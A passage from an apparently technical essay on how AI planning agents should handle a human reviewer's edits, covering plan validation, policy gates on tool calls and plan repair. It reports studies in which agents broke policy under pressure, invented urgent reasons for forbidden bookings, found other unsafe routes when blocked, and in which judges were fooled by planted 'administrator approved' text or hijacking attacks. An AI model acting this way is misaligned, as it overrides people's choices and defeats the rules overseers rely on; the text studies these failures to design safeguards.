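Sometimes both parties send standard terms that conflict, then perform the contract anyway. UNCITRAL found two main approaches to these cases. Some courts keep the terms on which the parties agree and replace the conflicting ones with the convention's default rules. Others apply the terms of whoever made the last offer before performance began. The second approach resembles substitution, since the reviewer made the last change and the agent then started booking. The first approach would keep the hotel but discard the 13:00 flight and the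 10:30 taxi, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewer's authority to choose the flight.

### Evidence of preference

An edit also carries information about the person who made it. Let w stand for what the reviewer wants, such as a low price or an early arrival, and let e be the edit. The agent starts with a probability for each possible w and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(w | e) ∝ P(e | w) · P(w)

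A wish becomes more probable if people who have it are likely to make this edit. The agent then runs the plan it expects the reviewer to value most. The formula doesn't require that plan to contain a′.

Chu-Carroll and Carberry's program represents preferences more simply, which makes the consequence easy to see. It gives each preference a strength from 1 to 6 and rates how closely each option matches it, with 3 for an exact match. It multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for each option. For one student, a course on formal languages scored 43 out of a possible 48 and a course on algorithms scored 29, mainly because the algorithms course met at eight in the morning.

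Suppose that the travel agent scores flights in this way, and that there is a third flight, which costs $270, has one stop and lands at 10:15. The agent initially gives a low price a strength of 2, an arrival in time for the 10:30 taxi a strength of 3, and a non-stop flight a strength of 1. After the edit, it raises the strength of a low price to 5, the lowest whole number at which the reviewer's flight beats the original one:

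| Flight | Match on price | Match on arrival | Match on non-stop | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $320, lands 10:00, non-stop | 1 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| $250, lands 13:00, non-stop | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| $270, lands 10:15, one stop | 2 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 19 |

The third flight now has the highest score. If the agent books it, the trip costs $490, the taxi and lunch can stay as planned, and the reviewer gets a flight they did not choose.

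That may well be a better trip. The reviewer might not have known about the third flight, and would be glad to save $50 and still make the lunch. An agent that ignores the evidence will also keep making the same mistakes, such as proposing a $300 hotel to someone who has just given up a morning to save $70.

But the agent has guessed at the reason for the edit. The reviewer may have wanted to sleep late or avoid an airline, in which case the agent was wrong to give a low price more weight. Even if it guessed correctly, the agent isn't entitled to override an explicit choice. It would be safer to keep the reviewer's flight and use what it has learned only for choices that are still open, or to mention the third flight and ask whether the reviewer prefers it.

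### Standing rule

A reviewer who changes the same thing every week probably wants the agent to stop proposing it. On this reading, the edit creates a rule with a condition c and a constraint φ. Whenever a later problem Πₖ meets c, the agent solves Πₖ × φ instead of Πₖ.

The edit supplies an example of φ but gives no information about c. It doesn't determine φ either, since the same flight may not exist next month. "Book the cheapest flight" and "arrive after noon" both fit the reviewer's choice of a $250 flight landing at 13:00. If next month's options are a $230 flight landing at 08:00 and a $310 flight landing at 13:00, the two rules select different flights.

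Krarup and colleagues warn against this kind of generalisation, because a restriction that led to a satisfactory plan for one problem may not do so for a different starting state or goal. For example, the reviewer might accept a late lunch with this client but not a late arrival at a board meeting. Generalising may also exceed the reviewer's authority, since permission to edit one traveller's booking may not include the right to set a policy for everyone who uses the agent.

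A reviewer can read a rule such as "book the cheapest flight" and correct or delete it, whereas a change in a learned preference's strength from 2 to 5 is harder to notice. But a preference is more flexible, since later edits can outweigh it, while a rule applies until someone cancels it. So an agent should probably not create a rule from a single edit unless the reviewer asks for one.

### Which readings can be combined

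An edit can mean several things at once. Sidner noted that each message in the artificial language could serve only one function, but that people's remarks often serve several. For example, a reviewer can want the 13:00 flight today and also want the agent to remember that price matters.

Substitution, constraint and counter-proposal mainly affect the current plan, while evidence of preference and standing rules can also affect later plans. An agent can therefore book exactly what the reviewer typed and still learn from the edit. A standing rule always has to be combined with one of the other readings to determine what happens to the current plan.

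Substitution and constraint agree whenever the substituted plan is valid. For example, if the reviewer switches to another taxi firm with the same price and pick-up time, the substituted plan is a solution of Π × φ, so the agent can run it without further changes. When the substituted plan is invalid, as with the 13:00 flight, the two readings conflict.

Between these two readings there are many intermediate ones, because constraints can be added together. Krarup and colleagues write this as

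Π × φₓ = ((Π × φ₁) × φ₂) … × φₙ

and observe that, for any valid plan, some sequence of constraints rules out every other plan. A reviewer who changes the flight could add "keep the hotel", which stops the planner from switching to the $140 one. Each such lock makes the constraint reading more like substitution. If the reviewer locks the taxi and the lunch as well, no valid plan is left, and the agent has found the conflict without changing anything.

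The constraint reading also works well with counter-proposals. The agent can solve the restricted problem, show the result and wait for the reviewer to respond. This removes much of the danger of unseen changes, but the reviewer has to make another decision. In Krarup and colleagues' program, users can explore several alternatives in any order and still return to the original plan.

### Letting the reviewer say which is meant

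Software cannot determine what an edit means from the edit alone. Sidner holds that whether a remark is a counter-proposal depends on the beliefs and intentions behind it, not on how it relates to earlier remarks. The interface therefore has to prompt the user for the meaning or offer a different control for each one.

The program by He and colleagues takes the second approach, offering direct editing and separate buttons labelled "Entire Replan" and "Targeted Replan". Participants weighed effort against control and risk. They saw direct editing as laborious but safe, and compared replanning the whole plan to rolling dice. Targeted replanning was harder to use, partly because they had to select the right part of the plan themselves. An interface for the trip should therefore find the affected steps for the reviewer.

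After the change of flight, it could highlight the taxi, lunch and email and offer these choices:

- **Change only the flight.** The other steps run as proposed.
- **Change the flight and adjust these steps.** The hotel stays locked unless the reviewer unlocks it.
- **Show me the options first.** Nothing runs yet.

A separate checkbox, unticked by default, could be labeled "Do this on later trips too". If the reviewer ticks it, the agent should state the rule and ask which trips it covers. The agent should also ask before using the edit to learn the reviewer's preferences, if that could change what it books.

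The labels need to be this specific because even "OK" can be ambiguous. In Rich and Sidner's program, "Ok" accepts a proposal if the agent has just made one, and otherwise usually hands control to the agent. A reviewer who clicks "OK" after typing a flight number could mean "book this flight" or "take it from here".

Asking too many questions would defeat the purpose, because a reviewer who sees the same three choices after every edit may stop reading them. Participants in the study by He and colleagues checked results less carefully as they grew tired. The agent can skip the question when substitution already gives a valid plan, as with the change of taxi firm, but it needs to ask when different readings of the edit would lead to different bookings.

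The reviewer may also close the window without answering. Under Article 19, silence is enough to accept an immaterial change but not a material one, and UNCITRAL cites a French decision that a buyer who stayed silent had not accepted the seller's late terms. By the same principle, the agent could correct the spelling of the client's name in the email, but it should not book a 13:30 taxi or ask the client to move the lunch.

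## Conditions an edited plan should meet before it runs

Whatever the edit means, five conditions are worth checking before the agent runs the resulting plan. Let π be the plan the agent proposed, a the action in it that the reviewer replaced, a′ the replacement, and π′ = ⟨b₁, …, bₙ⟩ the plan that would now run. G is the goal, and P is the set of action sequences that the rules allow, such as those that cost at most $600. The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", and keep(π′) is the set of steps in π that π′ leaves unchanged.

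| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | a′ ∈ π′ and a ∉ π′ | The plan contains the reviewer's change and no longer contains the step it replaced |
| Executability | γ(sᵢ₋₁, bᵢ) exists for every i from 1 to n | Every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes |
| Goal | sₙ ⊨ G, or sₙ ⊨ G′ for a new goal G′ that the reviewer has accepted | The plan still reaches the goal, or the reviewer knows that the goal has changed |
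| Policy | π′ ∈ P | The rules that bound the agent's proposal also bind the edited plan |
| Minimal change | No plan π″ that meets the other four conditions has keep(π″) ⊃ keep(π′) | Nothing else changes without need |

The executability and goal conditions come from research on checking plans. The policy condition comes from computer security, and the other two come from logical theories of how a rational agent should change its mind.

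### Stepping through a plan

A plan validator is a program that checks a finished plan against a description of the starting state, the possible actions and the goal. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Start in state s₀.
2. Take the next action and look up its preconditions in the current state.
3. If one of them is false, stop and report the fault. Otherwise, apply the action's effects to get the next state.
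4. After the last action, check whether the goal holds.

A plan's trace is the series of states the validator passes through. In PDDL2.1, a language for describing planning problems, a plan is executable if its trace continues to the end of the plan (Long, 2003). When actions take time, an executable plan must also respect invariants, conditions that must hold for as long as an action lasts. For example, the traveller must stay in the city throughout the lunch.

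A validator can check a plan without information about who wrote each step, so it is well suited to plans that a person has edited. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) presented a validator for PDDL in *VAL* and linked it to mixed-initiative planning from the start. In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, they describe using it to develop a tool with which people and software construct plans for space operations.

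Suppose the agent substitutes the 13:00 flight and changes nothing else. The first action on the day of the trip is the 10:30 taxi, which requires the traveller to be at the airport. The traveller isn't there at 10:30, so the validator stops. If the agent moves the taxi to 13:30 and runs the validator again, the first action is now the 12:30 lunch, which fails because the traveller isn't in the city. A validator that stops at the first fault may need several rounds to show the full effect of an edit.

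The validator also depends on an accurate description. If a colleague is taking the 10:30 taxi but the description names the traveller as the passenger, the validator will reject a plan that would have worked. The reviewer should then correct the description rather than skip the check, because skipping it would also let through any other faults in the plan.

For agents that run on language models, often nobody has written such a description, and models are unreliable at producing one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. A plan could therefore pass a validator and still fail because the validator checked it against the wrong problem.

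### Enforcing rules on actions

The policy condition has to be separate because a valid plan can still break a rule. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that intends to buy food and then cleaning equipment, but has money for only one of them. The robot could buy both if it could rob a bank between the purchases. If robbery were the only way to buy both, the two intentions together could even imply that the robot will rob the bank. Nothing in the preconditions or the goal rules out the robbery.

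*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies software that enforces security rules on another program as it runs. An edit automaton is an abstract machine that reads the program's actions one at a time. It can let an action through, suppress it, insert an extra action, or stop the program. To replace an action, it suppresses one and inserts another. If a rule requires the hotel booking to come before the email to the client, but the agent tries to send the email first, the automaton could hold the email back, let the booking through, and then send the email. In this theory, the editor is a machine, so both the reviewer and the software that checks the result could edit the same trip.

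Two properties define good enforcement. If x is a proposed sequence of actions and g(x) is the sequence that actually runs, they are

soundness: g(x) ∈ P for every x

transparency: if x ∈ P, then g(x) = x

Soundness means that no forbidden sequence runs. Software that blocked everything would be sound, but it would violate transparency, which requires the software to leave permitted actions alone. Transparency protects the reviewer as well as the agent. If company rules allow the $250 flight, the software may not replace it with a flight on a preferred airline.

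*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents that use tools. A gate must allow, block or replace each call before it runs, and it can't undo a call that has already run. Ray also defines transparency more strictly, requiring a permitted action to go through when its turn comes. Given perfect information about the facts a policy mentions, a gate can be both sound and transparent only if the policy is a safety policy, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point and no later action can put it right. The gate must also be able to recognise which sequences are still acceptable. Replacing actions instead of blocking them doesn't let a gate enforce any additional policies, though it may let the agent get more done.

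A $600 spending limit is a safety policy, because the agent breaks it as soon as the total passes $600. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety policy, because a confirmation could always come later. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the agent sends the confirmation, but a gate can't. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to send one.

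Even for a safety policy, checking one call at a time can leave a plan half-finished. Suppose the reviewer had picked a $390 flight. A gate that adds up the spending would allow the flight and then the hotel, for a total of $570, but block the $40 taxi. The gate would have enforced the limit correctly, but the traveller would have a flight and a hotel with no transport booked into the city. If the software checks the whole edited plan before making the first call, it finds the problem before anything is booked.

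The gate also has to come after the last edit. Soundness covers every sequence that reaches the gate, regardless of who proposed it. But if the software checks the agent's proposal, shows it to the reviewer and then runs whatever comes back, the edited call never passes through the gate.

### Checks on language-model agents

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests such checks using a program called Agent-C in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Developers write rules about the order of calls, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Whenever the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether adding it to the calls so far would break a rule. If so, the model has to generate another. With Agent-C, the share of cases in which the agent followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from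 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied airline tools that accept any well-formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failures they observed left a wrong booking in the database without any error message. They added four short checks that read the database before a call could change it. The agent then completed more tasks, and did so again in a second set of runs. The improvement came mostly from tasks where a check blocked a call, whose completion rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

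Ray instead used small language models to judge each call in a test where attackers tried to hijack an agent. The stricter judge cut successful attacks from 45 in 949 runs to 4, but it stopped 78% of calls. A more lenient judge stopped 12% of calls, and 30 attacks succeeded.

The checks had opposite effects on how much the agents got done:

| Study | Agent and check | Tasks completed without the check | With the check |
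|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, written rules | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5, written rules | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini, written rules | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-5.2, written rules | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Ray | Small open model, strict judge | 25.4% | 18.0% |
| Ray | Small open model, lenient judge | 25.4% | 24.3% |

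The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, but the precision of the checks probably explains part of the difference in results. A correctly written rule about cancellations blocks only forbidden cancellations. One of Reddy and colleagues' checks was correct all 161 times it blocked a call, while another was correct only 5% of the time. The checks also added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules.

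What an agent does after an action is blocked also matters. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which the software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. The finding rests on a single study, and they rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

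Two newer programs try to avoid the tax by checking where a plan is heading. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies the whole plan before any call runs. It checks that each call meets its tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. For example, it rejects a plan to cancel a reservation if the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown. During execution, it checks each call again and, if it blocks one, uses the verified plan to suggest a way forward. On 207 tasks, agents using SOTERIA never broke a rule and completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as agents using the best alternative.

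*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) checks before each call whether the agent could still finish the task within the rules afterwards. Its main example is a manual for booking business trips, which forbids flights under 500 km and requires the agent to check the distance before booking. MENTOR also treats the booking as a duty, and blocks the agent from declaring the task finished until the booking has succeeded. If the 12:30 lunch were a duty, a check of this kind could stop the 13:00 flight before the agent paid for it, whereas an ordinary spending gate would let the flight through.

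In these experiments, the checks applied to calls that language models had written. A gate can check a reviewer's call in the same way, but the agent should openly reject a forbidden edit rather than replace it. When Agent-C makes a model replace a forbidden call with a permitted one, it doesn't override anyone's choice. If it replaced the flight the reviewer had chosen, the plan would obey the rules but fail the success condition, and the reviewer might not notice.

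### Revising intentions

The success condition has its roots in the study of beliefs. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out postulates, now called AGM after their initials, for how a rational agent should revise its beliefs when it learns something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* lists eight. If K is the set of old beliefs, A the new one and K\*A the result, three of the central ideas are:

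- **Success.** A is in K\*A.
- **Consistency.** K\*A contains no contradiction unless K or A already did.
- **Minimal change.** If A does not contradict K, the agent adds A and whatever follows from it, and gives up nothing.

For instance, an agent that learns the 10:00 flight is delayed has to accept the new landing time and stop believing that the traveller will be in the city before noon. It has no reason to give up its belief about the hotel's address.

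Plans consist of intentions as well as beliefs. In van Zee and colleagues' opening story, a robot is told to buy ingredients at 14:00 and cook at 18:00. At noon, someone else tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours. The robot obeys, misses the shopping and cooks nothing, because it accepted the new instruction without checking which of its existing tasks depended on that time.

Their postulates are meant to prevent this. Let ψ stand for the agent's beliefs, I for its current intentions, i for the new intention and I′ for the revised set. A set of intentions is coherent with ψ if the agent considers it possible to carry out all of them. The postulates are:

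- **P1.** I′ is coherent with ψ.
- **P2.** If i on its own is coherent with ψ, then i is in I′.
- **P3.** If I and i are coherent together, I′ keeps everything in I and adds i.
- **P4.** I′ contains nothing except i and members of I.
- **P5.** The agent could not have kept any more of these intentions without losing coherence.

In the trip example, i is the intention to take the 13:00 flight, so P2 puts that flight in the plan. The old flight, the 10:30 taxi, the 12:30 lunch and the email announcing the lunch then have to go. P5 preserves the hotel, and P4 prevents the agent from adding a 13:30 taxi, so the revised plan consists of a flight and a hotel. This plan is coherent but not much use, because it no longer includes meeting the client. Van Zee and colleagues' postulates show which old steps can survive an edit, but they leave the choice of new actions to a separate planner.

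*Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) adds costs and values to a model of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The benefit of a set of intentions is the value of the desires it fulfils minus the cost of its actions, and a rational agent always has a set with the highest possible benefit. If several sets tie, the agent chooses the one that shares the most intentions with the old set. If there is still a tie, it chooses the one with the fewest intentions. Grant and colleagues favour changing as little as possible because it takes less effort and makes the agent more predictable to others who know the old plan. The second reason applies to a reviewer, who shouldn't have to reread the hotel booking.

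In their running example, also a trip, a man in Paris plans to take a taxi to the airport, eat there and fly to London, for a net benefit of 1,100 − 590 = 510. His spouse insists that he take the bus. The bus costs less but arrives too late for a good meal, so the best plan that includes it has a net benefit of 1,035 − 540 = 495.

Grant and colleagues consider several ways an agent could respond when an outsider, such as its owner, tells it to adopt an intention. In the weakest, the agent adopts the intention only if doing so loses no benefit. By that standard, the man would refuse to take the bus because it would reduce his benefit by 15. In the other responses, the agent revises its beliefs, lowers the cost of the action, or acquires a new desire, so that following the instruction becomes the rational choice. For example, when a boss orders an employee to take a taxi, the employee treats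 the taxi as free, since the company may be paying. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the new costs and values are arbitrary, and they assume that the person giving the instruction specifies which kind of revision to make.

The two theories differ on whether an instruction is evidence about the world. Van Zee and colleagues don't let a new intention change the agent's beliefs about what is possible, because this would be wishful thinking. Grant and colleagues allow such a change when the person giving the instruction may know more than the agent. In one of their examples, a man believes he already has a present for his son. His wife asks him to buy one, so he concludes that he was mistaken.

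The agent planning the trip faces the same choice. It could infer from the 13:00 flight that the client has already agreed to a later lunch. The reviewer may well know that the client agreed, but may also have forgotten about the lunch. A wrong inference would be serious, because the agent would have no reason to ask the client. It is safer for the agent to treat the edit as a change to what it intends, and to update its beliefs about the client's afternoon only on an explicit statement.

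### Why the trip cannot meet every condition

Suppose that the original goal includes lunch at 12:30, and that the reviewer has not changed it. Let f be the time when the flight lands, c the time when the taxi leaves the airport, and d the time when the lunch begins. Then

success: f = 13:00

executability: f ≤ c and c < d

unchanged goal: d = 12:30

Together, these require 13:00 ≤ c < 12:30. No such time exists, so no planner can solve this problem. A faster taxi wouldn't help, since the lunch begins before the plane lands.

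Each possible plan gives up something:

| Plan | Reviewer's flight included | Preconditions hold | Lunch at 12:30 | Within $600 | Original steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan ($540) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| New flight, rest unchanged ($470) | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| New flight, 13:30 taxi, 14:30 lunch, new email ($470) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| New flight and hotel only ($430) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
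| Third flight, landing at 10:15 ($490) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The number of original steps kept is a poor guide on its own. Among plans with the new flight, the one that keeps the most original steps doesn't work. If the preconditions have to hold, the hotel is the only original step that can be kept.

Any two of the three requirements are compatible. Without the edit, the original plan works. Without the preconditions, all five calls can succeed, but the traveller misses the lunch. If the client is free at 14:30 and the reviewer accepts moving the lunch to that time, the third plan in the table meets every condition. The goal condition allows changes that the reviewer has accepted because otherwise the agent would have to refuse the edit or ignore part of the goal.

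### Which condition should give way

The theories rank the conditions differently:

| Theory | What takes priority | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| AGM | The new belief | Old beliefs that conflict with it |
| Van Zee and colleagues | Coherence, then the new intention | Old intentions, or the new one if it is impossible by itself |
| Grant and colleagues, weakest instruction | The highest benefit | The new intention |
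| Grant and colleagues, stronger instructions | The new intention | Beliefs, costs or desires |
| Ray | The policy | The proposed action |

Some of these differences come from different assumptions about the source of the new item. In AGM, the agent has already decided to believe the new information. Van Zee and colleagues follow this approach and treat the decision to accept an intention as a separate check. Security researchers assume that a proposed action may be an attack. A reviewer's edit falls between these cases because the reviewer has authority but can still make mistakes.

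Executability should rank near the top for edits because nobody can waive it. Even if a reviewer insists on the 10:30 taxi, the traveller can't take it while still in the air. The policy condition should rank beside executability, at least until someone with the right authority changes the rule. Minimal change should rank last. It helps in choosing between otherwise acceptable plans, such as one that keeps the $180 hotel and one that switches to the $140 hotel unasked, but it doesn't justify running a plan that doesn't work.

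The hard case is a conflict between success and the goal. An agent that ranks the edit first follows the reviewer's most recent choice but could move the lunch, while one that ranks the goal first serves the purpose of the trip but could discard the flight. With either fixed order, the agent settles a question the reviewer may not have considered. The reviewer chose the flight and presumably still wants the lunch, so a better rule is for the agent to give up neither without the reviewer's agreement.

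Grant and colleagues' weakest kind of instruction is unsuitable for most edits. It would let the agent refuse a change just because it scores the edited plan slightly lower, and reviewers often edit plans because the agent's scoring leaves something out.

### Can a reviewer override a rule?

Suppose the reviewer wants a $400 flight, which brings the trip to $620, over the $600 limit. If the reviewer set the limit, they can raise it with another edit. If the reviewer's employer set it, the reviewer needs the employer's permission, or a rule that already allows exceptions. If the law forbids a booking, neither of them can authorise it.

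In each case, the agent should treat an override as a change to the rules, replacing P with a new set P′ and checking whether π′ ∈ P′. Switching off the check for this plan would also switch off every other rule, so a reviewer with permission to spend $620 could also have the plan send the client's details to a stranger, which that permission doesn't cover.

Some overrides are worth allowing, because software may encode a rule badly, as with Reddy and colleagues' check that was right only 5% of the time, and rules written in advance won't cover every emergency. But an override weakens what the software can guarantee. Ray notes that a human who decides on blocked actions fits into the theory only if they never approve one that breaks the policy. Overrides exist to approve such actions, so the most the software can guarantee is that no forbidden action runs without an authorised person's permission.

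That guarantee depends on identifying the authorised person, because insisting on an exception doesn't give a customer the authority to grant one. In one of Kamath and colleagues' test cases, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and is told to call any refusal unacceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

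Claims of authority can also mislead the software meant to check them. Ray took 35 harmful requests and added a short passage to each claiming that an administrator had already approved it. The share of requests missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 language-model judges. Ray also gave judges pairs of calls that were identical except for whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. One small judge did little better than chance at identifying the unauthorised call, while a larger one was right about 97% of the time. Permission for an override should therefore come through a separate control that only the authorised person can use, not through text that the agent reads or writes.

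The same applies to exceptions within a rule. The travel manual in Anand and colleagues' example allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. Agents often made up an urgent reason and tried to book business class. A reviewer who changes "economy" to "business" might have a real urgent reason, but the edit doesn't include it. The agent should ask for the reason and record that the reviewer gave it.

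## Repairing the rest of the plan after an edit

A plan validator can show that the 13:00 flight leaves the 10:30 taxi without a passenger, but it can't build a trip that works. To do that, the agent has to find every step the new flight affects and change it, preferably without changing the hotel. It can use plan repair, which changes the existing plan only as much as needed, or replanning, which builds a new plan from scratch.

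### How far an edit reaches

The footprint of an edit differs from step to step:

| Edited step | Later steps that depend on it | Size of footprint |
|---|---|---|
| A, flight | C, D, E | 4 |
| B, hotel | E | 2 |
| C, taxi | D, E | 3 |
| D, lunch | E | 2 |
| E, email | None | 1 |

The average is (4 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 2.4 steps. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a general formula. Let n be the number of steps in a plan with dependency graph G, and let R(G) be the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. Then

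average footprint = 1 + R(G)/n

The 1 is the edited step itself, and R(G)/n is the average number of steps that depend on it. The trip has seven pairs in which one step depends on the other (A–C, A–D, A–E, B–E, C–D, C–E and D–E), which gives 1 + 7/5 = 2.4 again.

If no step depends on any other, an edit affects one step on average. If each of a plan's n steps depends on the one before, the average is (n + 1)/2, or 3 for a five-step trip. In a single chain of 30 steps, an edit affects 15.5 steps on average, but if those steps are split into five separate chains of six, the average is 3.5. An agent planning a week of client visits can therefore reduce the number of steps an edit affects by keeping the visits independent of one another.

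The formula assumes the reviewer is equally likely to edit any step, so someone who mostly changes flights will cause more disruption than the formula's average. But a footprint is an upper limit on what has to change. If the reviewer picks another flight that also lands at 10:00, the footprint still contains four steps, but the taxi, lunch and email can stay as they are.

### Finding what is broken and what is useless

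A footprint shows the agent which steps to recheck, but not what is wrong with each one. It also leaves out earlier steps that no longer serve a purpose. *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (Kambhampati and Hendler, 1992) addresses both problems with PRIAR, a program that records why each step is in the plan.

The record consists of validations, each with four parts:

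⟨E, nₛ, C, n_d⟩

In a validation ⟨E, nₛ, C, n_d⟩, the effect E of a source step nₛ satisfies the condition C of a destination step n_d. One validation in the trip is ⟨traveller lands at 10:00, A, traveller at the airport by 10:30, C⟩, where A and C are the source and destination steps. A validation is a causal link that also records which effect satisfies the condition. The goals count as conditions of a special last step, so the full set of validations explains why the plan achieves them.

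An edit can cause three kinds of fault in this set:

- **A missing validation.** Nothing in the plan supports a condition or a goal. This happens if the reviewer adds a dinner with a second client.
- **A failing validation.** The source step no longer has the effect, or another step could undo the effect before the plan needs it. The 13:00 flight causes a fault of this kind.
- **An unnecessary validation.** No chain of validations connects it to a goal. If the reviewer cancels the lunch and has no other business in the city, this is true of the link between the flight and the taxi.

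PRIAR then repairs the plan in three stages. First, it matches the old plan to the new problem and marks the differences. Next, it deletes the parts that are no longer necessary and inserts "refit tasks", such as "get the traveller from the airport to the client", where support is missing. Finally, a planner finds ways to carry out the refit tasks, favouring options with the least estimated disturbance to the rest of the plan.

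To estimate the disturbance, PRIAR attaches three lists to each part of the plan. For the taxi, they would show that the traveller must be in the city for the lunch, that the traveller must be at the airport to take the taxi, and that the hotel booking must stay in place during the ride. Any replacement for the taxi has to get the traveller to the city, can assume the traveller is at the airport, and must not interfere with the hotel booking.

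In tests on block-stacking problems, modifying a plan this way took as much as 10 to 100 times less computation than planning from scratch. Kambhampati and Hendler mention handling users' changes as one purpose of plan modification, but their system, PRIAR, accepts only changes to the starting state or the goals. A reviewer's change of flight would first have to be turned into a goal, as Krarup and colleagues do when they rewrite planning problems.

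### Repair in hierarchical plans

Many planners start with a broad task, such as visiting a client, and use methods to break it into smaller tasks until only actions remain. "Get from the airport to the city", for example, could have one method that uses a taxi and another that uses a train. The tasks and actions form a tree, so if the taxi firm cancels, a repair program can replace one small branch.

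Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, examined three such programs:

- **IPyHOPPER** goes to the task that produced the failed action and tries its other methods. It then simulates the rest of the plan and repairs any further failure in the same way. If no method works, it moves up the tree to a larger task.
- **SHOPFIXER** uses a graph of causal links to find the first step that will fail. It also checks the conditions of the methods that put that step in the plan. When it has to reconsider, it can jump straight back to a relevant decision instead of undoing recent decisions one by one.
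- **REWRITE** turns the repair into a new planning problem. The new plan has to begin with exactly the actions that have already run, but is otherwise free to differ from the old one.

Zaidins and colleagues proved that these programs solve different problems. IPyHOPPER can in principle find every repair that SHOPFIXER can, plus some that break a method's conditions. REWRITE can find repairs that neither of the others can, but it misses some of theirs. In one case, a satellite's instrument lost its calibration before it could make an observation. The other two programs recalibrated it, but REWRITE found no solution because the planning methods never allow two calibrations without an observation between them.

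The researchers also introduced random faults into plans for satellites, planetary rovers and a factory. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER repaired every satellite plan, while REWRITE repaired between 60% and 85%. IPyHOPPER was often the fastest on small problems but did worse on larger ones. On the last rover problem, it repaired only 36% of the plans, while SHOPFIXER repaired all of them. REWRITE was usually the slowest, although its designers had not yet tried to make it fast.

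The differences in definition matter for edits. If a reviewer changes the flight before anything has run, REWRITE has no earlier actions to preserve, so it amounts to replanning and could switch hotels. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER are designed to confine their changes to a small part of the tree, but whether that protects the hotel depends on how the tree groups tasks. If the flight and the hotel both belong to a task called "book travel", repairing that task could replace both.

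### Keeping the old plan can be harder than starting again

It seems obvious that fixing a plan should take less work than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that this is not true in the worst case. They compared two questions:

- Is there a plan that solves the new problem?
- Is there a plan that solves the new problem and keeps at least k steps of the old plan?

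In general, both questions are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Having the old plan therefore doesn't guarantee less work. For some restricted kinds of planning, the second question is harder than the first. A computer can answer the first in polynomial time, meaning the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem, but the second is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems. The second question remains NP-complete even when the old and new problems have the same starting state and their goals differ in a single fact.

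The difficulty is deciding what to keep. A planner that starts from scratch can stop at the first plan that works, but one that has to keep as much as possible must also show that no working plan keeps more. The five steps of the trip have only 2⁵ = 32 subsets, so a computer could try them all, but a 30-step plan has more than a billion.

Nebel and Koehler also showed that first finding the largest reusable part of a plan and then filling the gaps doesn't avoid the problem, because finding that part is at least as hard as planning. They applied this result to PRIAR, which chooses in polynomial time which parts to keep. It therefore can't always keep as much as possible, even though Kambhampati and Hendler describe its changes as minimal. An agent that promises to make only necessary changes may likewise be unable to compute which changes those are.

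The hardness result for easy planning problems holds when kept steps count only if they stay in their original order. Nebel and Koehler found no such case when the steps could count in any order.

They concluded that keeping as much of the plan as possible is a poor way to save computing time, and makes sense only when dropping already planned steps has a downside. This is often true when a reviewer edits a plan, because the reviewer has to reread whatever the agent changes.

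### How much of the plan survives in practice

Typical plans can be much easier to repair than the worst case. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared replanning with a repair program based on an existing planner, LPG. Repair preserved more of the old plan and could be faster. According to Tewari's summary, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions on the DriverLog-Time test problems, while replanning changed 66.0%. The advantage of repair grew with problem size.

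These findings are compatible with Nebel and Koehler's proofs. The repair program searches for a working plan close to the old one, but it may not find the closest.

Plan stability is the degree to which the old plan survives in the new one. Fox and colleagues measure the distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

D(π, π′) = |π ∖ π′| + |π′ ∖ π|

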